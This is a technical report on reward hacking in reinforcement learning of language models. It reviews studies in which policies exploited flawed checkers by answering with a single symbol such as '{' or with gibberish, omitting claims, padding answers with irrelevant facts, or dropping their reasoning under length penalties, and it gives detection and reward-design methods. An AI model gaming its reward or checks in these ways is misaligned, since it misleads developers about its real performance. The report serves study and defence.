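A larger model is not necessarily a safer checker, as the two Qwen columns show. Asking the checker to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help, but adding training data did. Zhao and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter checker trained on the mixture accepted almost none of the ten responses, although none of them appeared among the added fragments. It still agreed closely with human judges, with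 a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

### A more accurate checker that accepted a single symbol

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (May 2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues showed how a checker can improve on a test set but get worse as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. A rule-based program compared each answer with the reference. It rejected correct answers in unfamiliar notation, such as 45° for π/4, so a language model rechecked the answers it rejected.

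For the second opinion, Huang and colleagues first used an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On the answers the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73.

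To detect reward hacking, they sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o score the policy's answers as an oracle, a judge whose verdict they treated as the truth. GPT-4o had agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93). With the fine-tuned checker, the training reward and the oracle's score stayed together for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, and the oracle's score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

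The two scores separated at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and after about 200 steps on general science questions. On the science benchmark, the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker scored 35.9%, compared with 41.4% for the policy trained with rules alone and 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers directly, with 13 kinds of degenerate or manipulative answers to 471 questions.

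| Second-opinion checker | Recall | Accepts symbols such as "{" | Accepts gibberish | Best average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules only | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, not fine-tuned | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 55.6 |
| xVerify 3B | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | not reported |

The direct test would have flagged the fine-tuned checker, but it did not predict which run would fail. The original DeepSeek model accepted symbols almost as often, yet the policy never exploited it. Fine-tuning halved the checker's acceptance of gibberish, but the policy still found that exploit. Even a 10% acceptance rate can be enough for GRPO to learn from, because if one of eight rollouts earns 1 and the others earn 0, that rollout's advantage is +2.65. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would have exploited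 the original model too.

Huang and colleagues attribute the added weakness of their fine-tuned checkers to fine-tuning, but the prompts also differed. The fine-tuned checkers' prompts included the question, while the other checkers' prompts had only the two answers to compare. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question makes a checker much harder to fool. The prompt may also explain a large disagreement between the two studies. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about half of the single-symbol answers in the table from Zhao's study, but only 0.4% in Huang's, where the prompt omitted the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. A test result therefore applies only to the exact prompt used.

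The xVerify checker was safer even though its prompt included the question. It gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, so an answer has no reasoning to influence. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's score throughout.

Both studies examine checkers that compare an answer with a reference. An agent is more likely to exploit a claim checker with one safe sentence than with a lone "{", and a minimum length that blocks the "{" may still let the sentence through.

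### Accuracy and generosity are different properties

The fourth step needs judges better than the training checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by Scale AI, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The checker decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

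Before training, the study compared candidate checkers with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The percentages below are shares of all criteria. The last column, calculated for this report, is the share wrongly credited minus the share wrongly rejected, which is how much more credit a checker gives than the panel does.

| Checker and domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Excess credit |
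|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | +15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, medical | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | +36.1 |

The study chose GPT-4o-mini as its "weak" checker, with agreement it summarises as 76–82%, and GPT-OSS-120B as its "strong" one, with 92%. Ji and colleagues had called GPT-4o-mini "strong" because it gave a high share of supported labels. The two descriptions don't conflict, because that share measures how generous a checker is, while agreement with better judges measures how accurate it is. On the science questions, GPT-4o-mini was both generous and inaccurate. Its accuracy in the Pittsburgh experiments is unknown, since nobody compared its labels there with those of a panel or human readers.

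Under GRPO, a checker that scores answers too high does harm when it inflates some rewards more than others and the policy can learn to write the answers that benefit. Adding 0.15 to every answer's reward does no harm, because the group's mean rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change.

### The exploitation rate

To measure that harm during training, the Scale AI study evaluated the policy on 300 fixed test questions every 25 iterations. Its *exploitation rate* is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

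$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)} J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test questions, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training checker credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the checker newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count as rejected, which makes the measure conservative.

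| Checker used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward climbed while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off, whereas the two scores rose together with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint. Exploitation also rose under GPT-4o-mini in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the study trained each configuration only once.

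The trend in the rate is more informative than its level. Answers to the same question vary between samples, so some criteria will be newly credited by chance even if the policy has learned nothing, and many of these credits are likely to be checker mistakes. This may partly explain why the rate never fell below 15% with an accurate checker.

A panel can also miss the same failures as the reward. If three excellent judges check only whether an answer's claims have support, they will approve an 85-character answer that makes a single safe claim, and the exploitation rate will stay at zero while the agent learns to say less. The panel should therefore separately judge whether the answer tells the user enough, without seeing the training criteria.

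The Scale AI study shows how much this can matter, though its policy erred in the opposite direction. On medical questions, panel judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A plausible reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content, though the study's evidence for this is correlational.

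### Why training logs cannot replace the panel

Using the training record avoids expensive panel calls, but Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Their result covers a checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Only the checker's verdicts influence training, so the record has the same statistical distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Any alarm computed from the record alone therefore goes off equally often in both cases.

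The proof assumes that nobody has other information about correctness. A developer who sees the answer "{" has such information, so logs are still useful for finding suspicious rollouts. To confirm the suspicion, someone has to label a sample of the accepted answers. In experiments, Moya and colleagues also used such labels to correct the training updates, which led to fewer wrong accepted answers and more correct ones.

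The Scale AI study offers a cheaper signal, which it calls the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the method measures how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas GPT-4o-mini's reward peaked at or near the end of training. Moya and colleagues' argument implies that this pattern isn't guaranteed to hold in other runs, but the gap can help a team decide when to run the panel.

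Checks have to continue throughout training because a shortcut can appear late. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a checker, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They tracked the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut, and dated the start of hacking to the step at which both had passed a threshold. Hacking started in six of their eight settings, between steps 68 and 478.

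Gaming started sooner when the rewarded habit tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps. On one dataset, the use of favoured words had the strongest association with success and started at step 116, while self-praise had the weakest and started at step 478. If this holds for search agents, brevity should spread fastest on questions where short answers are often right.

### An experiment in which the true reward is known

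Even a good panel makes mistakes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided them by choosing a task in which a program, the oracle, can compute the true reward of every rollout. The task is to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, which have 124,416 possible combinations. The oracle goes through these combinations to find every smallest set of features that is enough to force the decision. The true reward is an F1 score that combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

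They then built checkers with known defects and measured two properties before training. *Selection error* is the probability that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The *signed gap* is the checker's average score minus the true reward. A checker with a positive gap is *optimistic*.

A 4-billion-parameter policy with an initial true reward of 0.731 was then trained against each checker for 150 steps. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

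| Checker | Selection error | Features cited, start to end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 | 0.838; 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features force the decision? | 0.208 | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.504 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 0.714 |
| 15% random errors in reading the citations | 0.143 | 5.8 to 4.3; 3.9 to 4.5 | 0.678; 0.648 |

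The optimistic sufficiency and recall-only checkers could not detect padding, meaning cited features that were irrelevant to the decision. If three features force a decision, those three plus five irrelevant ones force it too. The policy learned to cite nearly every feature. In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Answer length did not reveal the padding, because the explanations became slightly shorter as the number of citations grew.

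The decision-only checker failed differently. Almost every rollout had the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards within each group were all equal and the policy learned nothing.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic checkers do more damage than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. The final rewards alone don't show this, since the recall-only run ended slightly above the runs with 15% random errors. The difference appears after adjusting for steps on which all rollouts tied, which made up half of the recall-only run and none of the random-error runs. In ten repeat runs with other software and a second model, the sufficiency checker always lowered the true reward relative to exact training, clearly in seven. The loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, so the experiment supports using selection error to rank checkers but not to predict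 how much damage they do.

A language-model judge, by contrast, did not measurably harm training. It overscored the untrained policy's explanations, giving them an average of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, but it mostly ranked them correctly, with a selection error of 0.090. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, level with exact training. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages.

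Unlike the recall-only checker, a support rate doesn't penalize omissions, so by the same logic a policy should learn to omit claims. Arunkumar and colleagues did not test a precision-only checker, so their results don't confirm this, but a developer can apply their audit directly. The developer takes full answers that experts consider good, deletes useful claims from copies of them, and counts how often the checker scores the shortened copy at least as high as the original.

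### What to log during training

A team should use the same questions at every checkpoint and separate those that need a short fact from those that need an explanation. It should also use enough questions to keep the sampling error small. For a yes-or-no panel score near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 300 questions and 1.6 with 1,000. Calculating each share among the highest-scoring rollouts also helps, because a shortcut should become common there first. Ordinary benchmark scores are not enough on their own, since they can be slow to reflect broken behaviour.

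None of the patterns below proves by itself that a model is taking a shortcut. For example, in Arunkumar and colleagues' runs with the exact reward, explanations shrank from 65 to 54 words and from 67 to 50 while the true reward rose.

| What to log | Pattern that signals a shortcut | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Brevity: length falls and the checker's score rises, but the panel finds more omissions | The policy has dropped filler or repetition |
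| Claims per answer | Brevity: the count falls towards one while the support rate rises | The policy has stopped making false or irrelevant claims |
| Share of rollouts without a search | Search avoidance: the share rises on questions that the policy gets wrong without searching | The policy has learned which questions it can answer reliably from memory, or the search tool is failing |
| Share of rollouts without an answer | Answer avoidance: the share rises, even on questions that the policy used to answer correctly | Rollouts are reaching the length or turn limit, or the new questions have no answer in the index |
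| Panel score, for support and for usefulness | Any shortcut: the checker's score rises while the panel's stays flat or falls | The panel received different evidence, or the change is within sampling error |
| Distribution of the checker's labels | Brevity: the supported share rises as claims disappear. Search avoidance: claims count as supported when no passages were retrieved | Better searches now find support for more claims. A sudden rise in neutral labels may mean that the software is cutting the evidence short |

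## Calculating whether a reward favours short answers

Before training starts, a designer can work out on paper which answer length would get the highest reward. The calculation needs only a rough estimate of how often the checker would support each claim the agent might make.

### The same four claims under four rewards

Take again the user who asks whether two medicines are safe together. Suppose the agent can make four claims, and the checker supports them with these probabilities:

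- the medicines can interact: 0.95
- the warning signs: 0.85
- what to do if the signs appear: 0.70
- the dose at which the risk begins: 0.50

The agent adds them in that order, and the checker's labels are independent of one another. The table gives the expected reward for each answer length.

| Claims in the answer | Support rate | Number of supported claims | All-or-nothing | F1 at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
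| 1 | **0.95** | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | **3.00** | 0.28 | **0.75** |

The expected support rate is the average of the probabilities, and the expected number of supported claims is their sum. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 only if the checker supports every claim, so its expected value is the product of the probabilities.

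F1 at K, written F1@K, combines the support rate with a form of recall. The designer chooses K, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If an answer makes $n$ claims and the checker supports $S$ of them, its support rate is $S/n$ and its recall is $S/K$, capped at 1. As long as $n$ is no larger than K, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+K}$$

For the full answer, $S$ is 3 on average, which gives 6/8 = 0.75.

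So the support rate and the all-or-nothing reward favour making one claim, while the other two favour making all four. This difference would quickly affect training with GRPO. If one rollout makes only the first claim, another makes all four, and the checker labels the shared claim the same way in both, then under the support rate the short answer scores higher 67% of the time, ties 28% of the time and scores lower 5% of the time. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the short answer never scores lower.

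Each reward also has a break-even point for adding one more claim.

| Reward | A further claim raises the expected reward if its chance of support is |
|---|---|
| Support rate | above the average of the claims already in the answer |
| Number of supported claims | above zero |
| All-or-nothing | never high enough, since even a certain claim only breaks even |
| F1@K, up to K claims | above half of the current expected score |

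With three claims in the answer, F1@4 is 0.71, so adding a fourth raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above 0.36. The claim about the dose has a 0.5 chance, so the reward favours including it. A reward that discourages brevity therefore also encourages some guessing, and a wrong dose may harm the user more than a missing one.

### When the assumptions fail

Assuming independence doesn't affect the first two rewards, or F1@K up to K claims, because they depend only on the individual probabilities. The all-or-nothing reward also depends on how the labels are related. If all four claims rest on the same passage, the full answer's chance could be as high as 0.50 instead of 0.28. That is still far below 0.95, because adding a claim can't make it more likely that every claim has support.

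The order in which the agent adds claims matters more. If a one-claim answer contained one of the four claims at random, its expected support rate would be 0.75, the same as the full answer's. If the agent started with the riskiest claim, the support rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 as the answer grew. Short answers score higher only when they keep the safer claims. GRPO reinforces the rollouts that happen to do this, so a cautious calculation adds the safest claim first.

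The probabilities must describe the training checker's labels, including its mistakes, not the truth of the claims. A designer can estimate them from the untrained policy's full answers, but they will change during training. If better searches bring the probabilities for all four claims close to 0.95, the support rate hardly falls as answers get longer, and the incentive to omit claims almost disappears.

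The table should also include any other terms in the reward, such as the medical agent's penalty for very short answers. The calculation values all claims equally, as claim checkers do, so the answer with the highest reward may be long but unhelpful.

### Corrections for short outputs, from 2002 to 2024

Researchers who evaluate text met this problem long before anyone trained search agents. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues scored machine translations by the share of their words and short phrases that also occur in human translations. This is a precision score, so a fragment can get full marks. Their example is the two-word output "of the", which has perfect precision because a reference contains that phrase. They multiplied precision by a *brevity penalty*, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference:

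$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The brevity penalty for the two-word output "of the" against a 16-word reference is $e^{-7}$, about 0.0009. Papineni and colleagues added up the lengths over a whole test set, so one short sentence barely lowered the score if the others were long enough. A reward scores every rollout separately, so the same formula is much stricter on short answers.

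*FActScore* (2023) also measures only precision, so its software applies BLEU's formula to the number of claims $n$, with a chosen number $\gamma$ (10 by default) in place of the reference length. It multiplies the support rate by $e^{\,1-\gamma/n}$ for answers with fewer than $\gamma$ claims. In the four-claim example, the one-claim answer scores 0.0001 and the full answer 0.17. With ten or more claims, the score is the plain support rate, so a policy would have no reason to go much beyond ten. But on a question that needs only three claims, the default rewards adding seven more.

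Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced F1@K in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They wanted a score that a response with a single supported fact could not max out, and no reference text lists every fact that a long answer might include. K stands in for that list:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of unsupported claims, and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0. Claims irrelevant to the question count toward neither $S$ nor $N$, which reduces the reward for padding.

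The choice of K largely decides which length wins. The next table uses the same four probabilities.

| K | 1 claim | 2 claims | 3 claims | 4 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.95** | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.63 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.72 | **0.83** | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.71 | **0.75** |

In this example the best answer has exactly K claims. F1@K favours short answers if K is too low, as a support rate does, and rewards almost any extra guess if K is too high. Wei and colleagues used K = 64 in part of their evaluation because that was the median number of facts in the responses they tested. With K = 64, adding a fourth claim to an answer that already has the first three would raise its expected score even if the new claim had only a 4% chance of being supported. This matters little when comparing finished models, but a policy in training could learn to exploit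 it. A designer should set K separately for each type of question, perhaps 1 for the singer's birthplace and 4 for the two medicines.

### Rewards that pay for shorter reasoning

The rewards discussed so far favour brevity as a side effect, but some developers reward it on purpose because reasoning models write long chains of thought even for trivial questions. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten such reasoning, gives the cost of long reasoning and users' waiting time as reasons for shortening it.

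A penalty on total tokens can shorten the reasoning, the answer, or both. In the mathematics experiments below, the answer is usually a number or a short expression, so nearly all the tokens are reasoning, and removing some of them harms the user only if more answers become wrong. A search agent's token count can also include an explanation that the user needs, and the agent may respond to the penalty by cutting that explanation instead of the redundant reasoning.

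The simplest penalty charges a fixed amount for every token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of this kind. A correct response of $L$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma L$, where $\gamma$ is now the price of one token, and a wrong one earns 0. With an invented price of 0.0001, a quick guess can beat careful work:

| Response | Tokens | Chance of being correct | Expected reward |
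|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate guess | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Full working | 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

A length penalty can make the policy stop even earlier if it also applies to wrong responses. On a hard question, 5,000 tokens of working with a 10% chance of success would earn 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 on average, whereas stopping at once incurs almost no penalty. Every further step is penalised in all rollouts, but only those that reach the right answer are rewarded.

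Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with GRPO and a linear length penalty on correct responses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, its average response fell from 1,683 to 421 tokens and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. Training with a related method and no length term had raised accuracy to 85.1%. A second model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2% as its responses shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens.

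They blame two features of the reward. The first is that wrong responses distort the comparison of lengths. If a share $\rho$ of a group's rollouts is correct and their average length is $\bar L$, the advantage of a correct rollout of length $L_i$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

$$A_i = (1-\rho) - \gamma\,(L_i - \rho \bar L)$$

If a quarter of the rollouts are correct, the formula compares each correct response with a quarter of the average correct length, so even a response of average length loses reward. But dividing by the standard deviation undoes much of this. If the correct rollouts are equally long and still earn more than 0, the penalty scales all their rewards by the same factor, and their final advantages don't change.

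The results fit poorly with the second explanation, that a fixed length penalty is too large for hard problems and too small for easy ones. Compared with training without a length penalty, accuracy fell by 9.0 percentage points on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, and by less than 2 points on each of the three harder ones. Another possible explanation is the rescaling in GRPO. When every rollout of an easy question is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and rescaling gives even a tiny length penalty its full effect.

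Peng and colleagues' fix also covers this case. They calculate a separate advantage for length by comparing correct responses only with one another, multiply it by the share of correct rollouts, and don't divide by the standard deviation. With this method, the first model reached 85.0% on GSM8K using 1,211 tokens. Without the multiplication, accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, dropped from 26.5% to 21.9%, which suggests that hard questions need the weaker penalty.

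Efficiency scores can hide a loss of accuracy. Peng and colleagues' score adds the share of tokens saved to the relative change in accuracy, multiplying accuracy losses by five. On GSM8K, the model trained with the linear penalty scores 0.75 − 5 × 0.063 = 0.44, well above the untrained model's 0, although it solves fewer problems. Zhu and Li list a simpler score, accuracy squared divided by length, which would rate the same change as a 3.5-fold improvement.

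### Why a relative length reward can rise while accuracy falls

Other rewards compare a response's length with that of the other rollouts for the same question. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, tested one that subtracts the following amount from the reward of each correct response:

$$\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)$$

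Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, $\alpha$ sets the weight, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before this deduction, a correct response earned 1, a wrong one −0.5 and one with an invalid format −1.

Suppose half of the correct responses are one standard deviation shorter than the mean and half are one standard deviation longer. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a short correct response earns 0.89 and a long one 0.71. If the long style is right 90% of the time, the short style earns more on average even when it is right only 72% of the time, so training can favour it despite an 18-point loss of accuracy. Once most responses are short, the mean length has fallen too, and the bonus goes to even shorter responses.

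In Liu and colleagues' run, the total reward rose while training accuracy at first fell, which they call reward hacking by overly concise responses. The relative bonus can't fully explain the rise, because its deduction averages about $\alpha/2$ per correct response however short the whole group becomes. Some of the rise may have come from fewer responses hitting the length limit, since a wrong answer in a valid format is penalised less than a response cut off before it gives an answer. With a fixed penalty per token on correct responses, shorter responses can raise the total directly, even if accuracy falls. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, going from 80% accuracy with 5,000 tokens to 75% with 1,000 tokens raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.68. With either kind of reward, the training log should show accuracy separately from the length term.

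On MATH500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 83.9% to between 74.4% and 78.1%, depending on the penalty weight $\alpha$. Accuracy was lowest at the smallest weight, 0.05. When all rollouts of a question are correct, GRPO's rescaling cancels $\alpha$, so lowering it doesn't weaken the penalty on easy questions.

Liu and colleagues did better with a step reward, which adds the same 0.5 to any correct response below a target length, however short it is. With a target of 4,096 tokens, MATH500 accuracy stayed at 83.9% while the average response shrank from 5,042 to 1,914 tokens. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 56.9% to 58.7%. Once every correct response is under the target, they all get the same bonus, so the pressure to shorten stops.

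### Reasoning that collapses without a length penalty

Reasoning can also disappear when the reward doesn't depend on length. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single hard geometry problem. The checker scored only the final answer, so answering "40" with no working earned full reward.

| Measure | Step 1 | Step 58 |
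|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 510.7 tokens | 45.7 tokens |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| AMC accuracy | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench accuracy | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before benchmark accuracy declined, so the drop in length was an early warning. Repeating a known answer is enough when there is only one question, but the policy also left out the working on problems that needed it.

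Training on one example doesn't always have this effect. In the same study, twenty runs that each used one easy or medium problem ended with MATH-500 scores between 64.6% and 72.0%. Hard problems had mixed results, and one raised the score to 71.4%. The danger seems to come from rare correct answers reached without valid reasoning, which GRPO rewards with a large advantage. A search agent produces the same kind of answer when it correctly guesses the answer to a difficult question from memory.

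A reward that never varies can also shorten answers. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve. Every rollout earned 0, so only the penalty for moving away from the reference model still influenced training. Responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this is probably because short responses incur less of that penalty. Their plot tracks the minimum length, so it doesn't show how many responses became that short. Still, a team whose checker gives every answer the same score shouldn't assume that the policy will stay as it was.

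Shorter reasoning can be a real improvement, though averages may overstate it. Fatemi and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight problems that it could sometimes solve, again without a length penalty. Across four benchmarks, its average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose only on the science and engineering benchmark, from 40.6% to 53.1%, and fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks.

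None of these experiments trained a search agent. A cautious way to apply their results is to count reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, set a target length only for the reasoning, and give the bonus only when the answer passes its own check. The four-claim calculation then still applies to the answer, because the length bonus doesn't depend on how many claims the answer contains.

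## Changing the reward so that informative answers win

One safe statement can get a higher support rate than a full answer, as the four-claim calculation showed. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the training reward. Some changes add a reward for detail or relevance, one gives credit only to answers without detected errors, and another only to sentences that the model wrote itself. Several of these changes made answers less brief but introduced other faults, including *padding*, the addition of true statements that the user doesn't need.

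In the experiments below, the models answered from memory or from passages supplied in the prompt. None were trained to choose their own searches, so the results show how each reward affects the answer only when there is no search to skip.

### Rewards for detail and relevance

Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer open questions from memory. Their checker was a faster version of VeriScore, which checks an answer claim by claim against Google Search results. If the checker supports $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the reward is

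$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

The first term is close to the support rate, and the 1 in its denominator avoids division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

Xilun Chen and colleagues then trained with different combinations of reward terms. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

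| Terms in the reward | Support rate | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, light detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance, light detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
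| Precision, relevance, heavy detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised the support rate by 24.7 percentage points. The number of supported claims also rose, so the model did not improve its score just by saying less. But GPT-4o judged its answers worse than the untrained model's, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

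With the light detail term, the model wrote even more supported claims and the win rate fell to 36.9%. The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. With the heavy detail weight, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than before training, but its win rate dropped below 50% again.

The model that Xilun Chen and colleagues present as their main result was trained with $\lambda = 0$, so its reward did not include the detail term. The model's 23% increase in supported claims came from the other two terms.

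### Why precision alone led to padding

Xilun Chen and colleagues warn that optimising for factuality alone makes answers much shorter, yet the number of supported claims increased in every reinforcement-learning run in the table. Part of the reason is the 1 in the denominator, which limits an answer with a single true claim to a reward of 1/2. The untrained model's average answer, with 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, already earns about 0.50, so cutting it to one certain claim would gain nothing. This only discourages extremely short answers, since five certain claims would earn 0.83.

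The more important reason is that the model had an almost unlimited supply of safe claims. In the four-claim example, each further claim was riskier than the last, but a model that may write about anything can add well-known facts instead. Any claim that is more likely to be supported than the answer's average raises the expected support rate. When that average is 45%, adding a textbook statement about immigration law raises it.

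The next table shows how the reward changes when an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 gains one more.

| Added claim | Precision term | Light detail term | Heavy detail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | +0.0064 | +0.0003 | +0.0032 |
| Unsupported | −0.0174 | 0 | 0 |

The precision term adds about twenty times as much reward for another true claim as the light detail term does, whether or not the claim is relevant. Padding therefore raised the reward even without the detail term. The detail term's small bonus also seems unlikely to have caused the whole drop in win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%. The training method was a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small. Some of the drop may be variation between training runs.

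The heavy detail term has a clearer effect. Without it, adding a claim to this answer raises the expected reward if the claim has at least a 73% chance of being supported. The term lowers that threshold to 65%, which fits the rise in unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0.

Answers did get shorter at an earlier stage of the same project. Before reinforcement learning, Xilun Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest support rate. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, although the example answers in the sampling prompt may have contributed. Choosing among ordinary answers by support rate tends to favour shorter ones, while reinforcement learning gives the model time to learn to pad its answers.

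Controlling length did not solve the problem either. In a separate run, they trained the model to prefer the more factual of two answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The support rate reached 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

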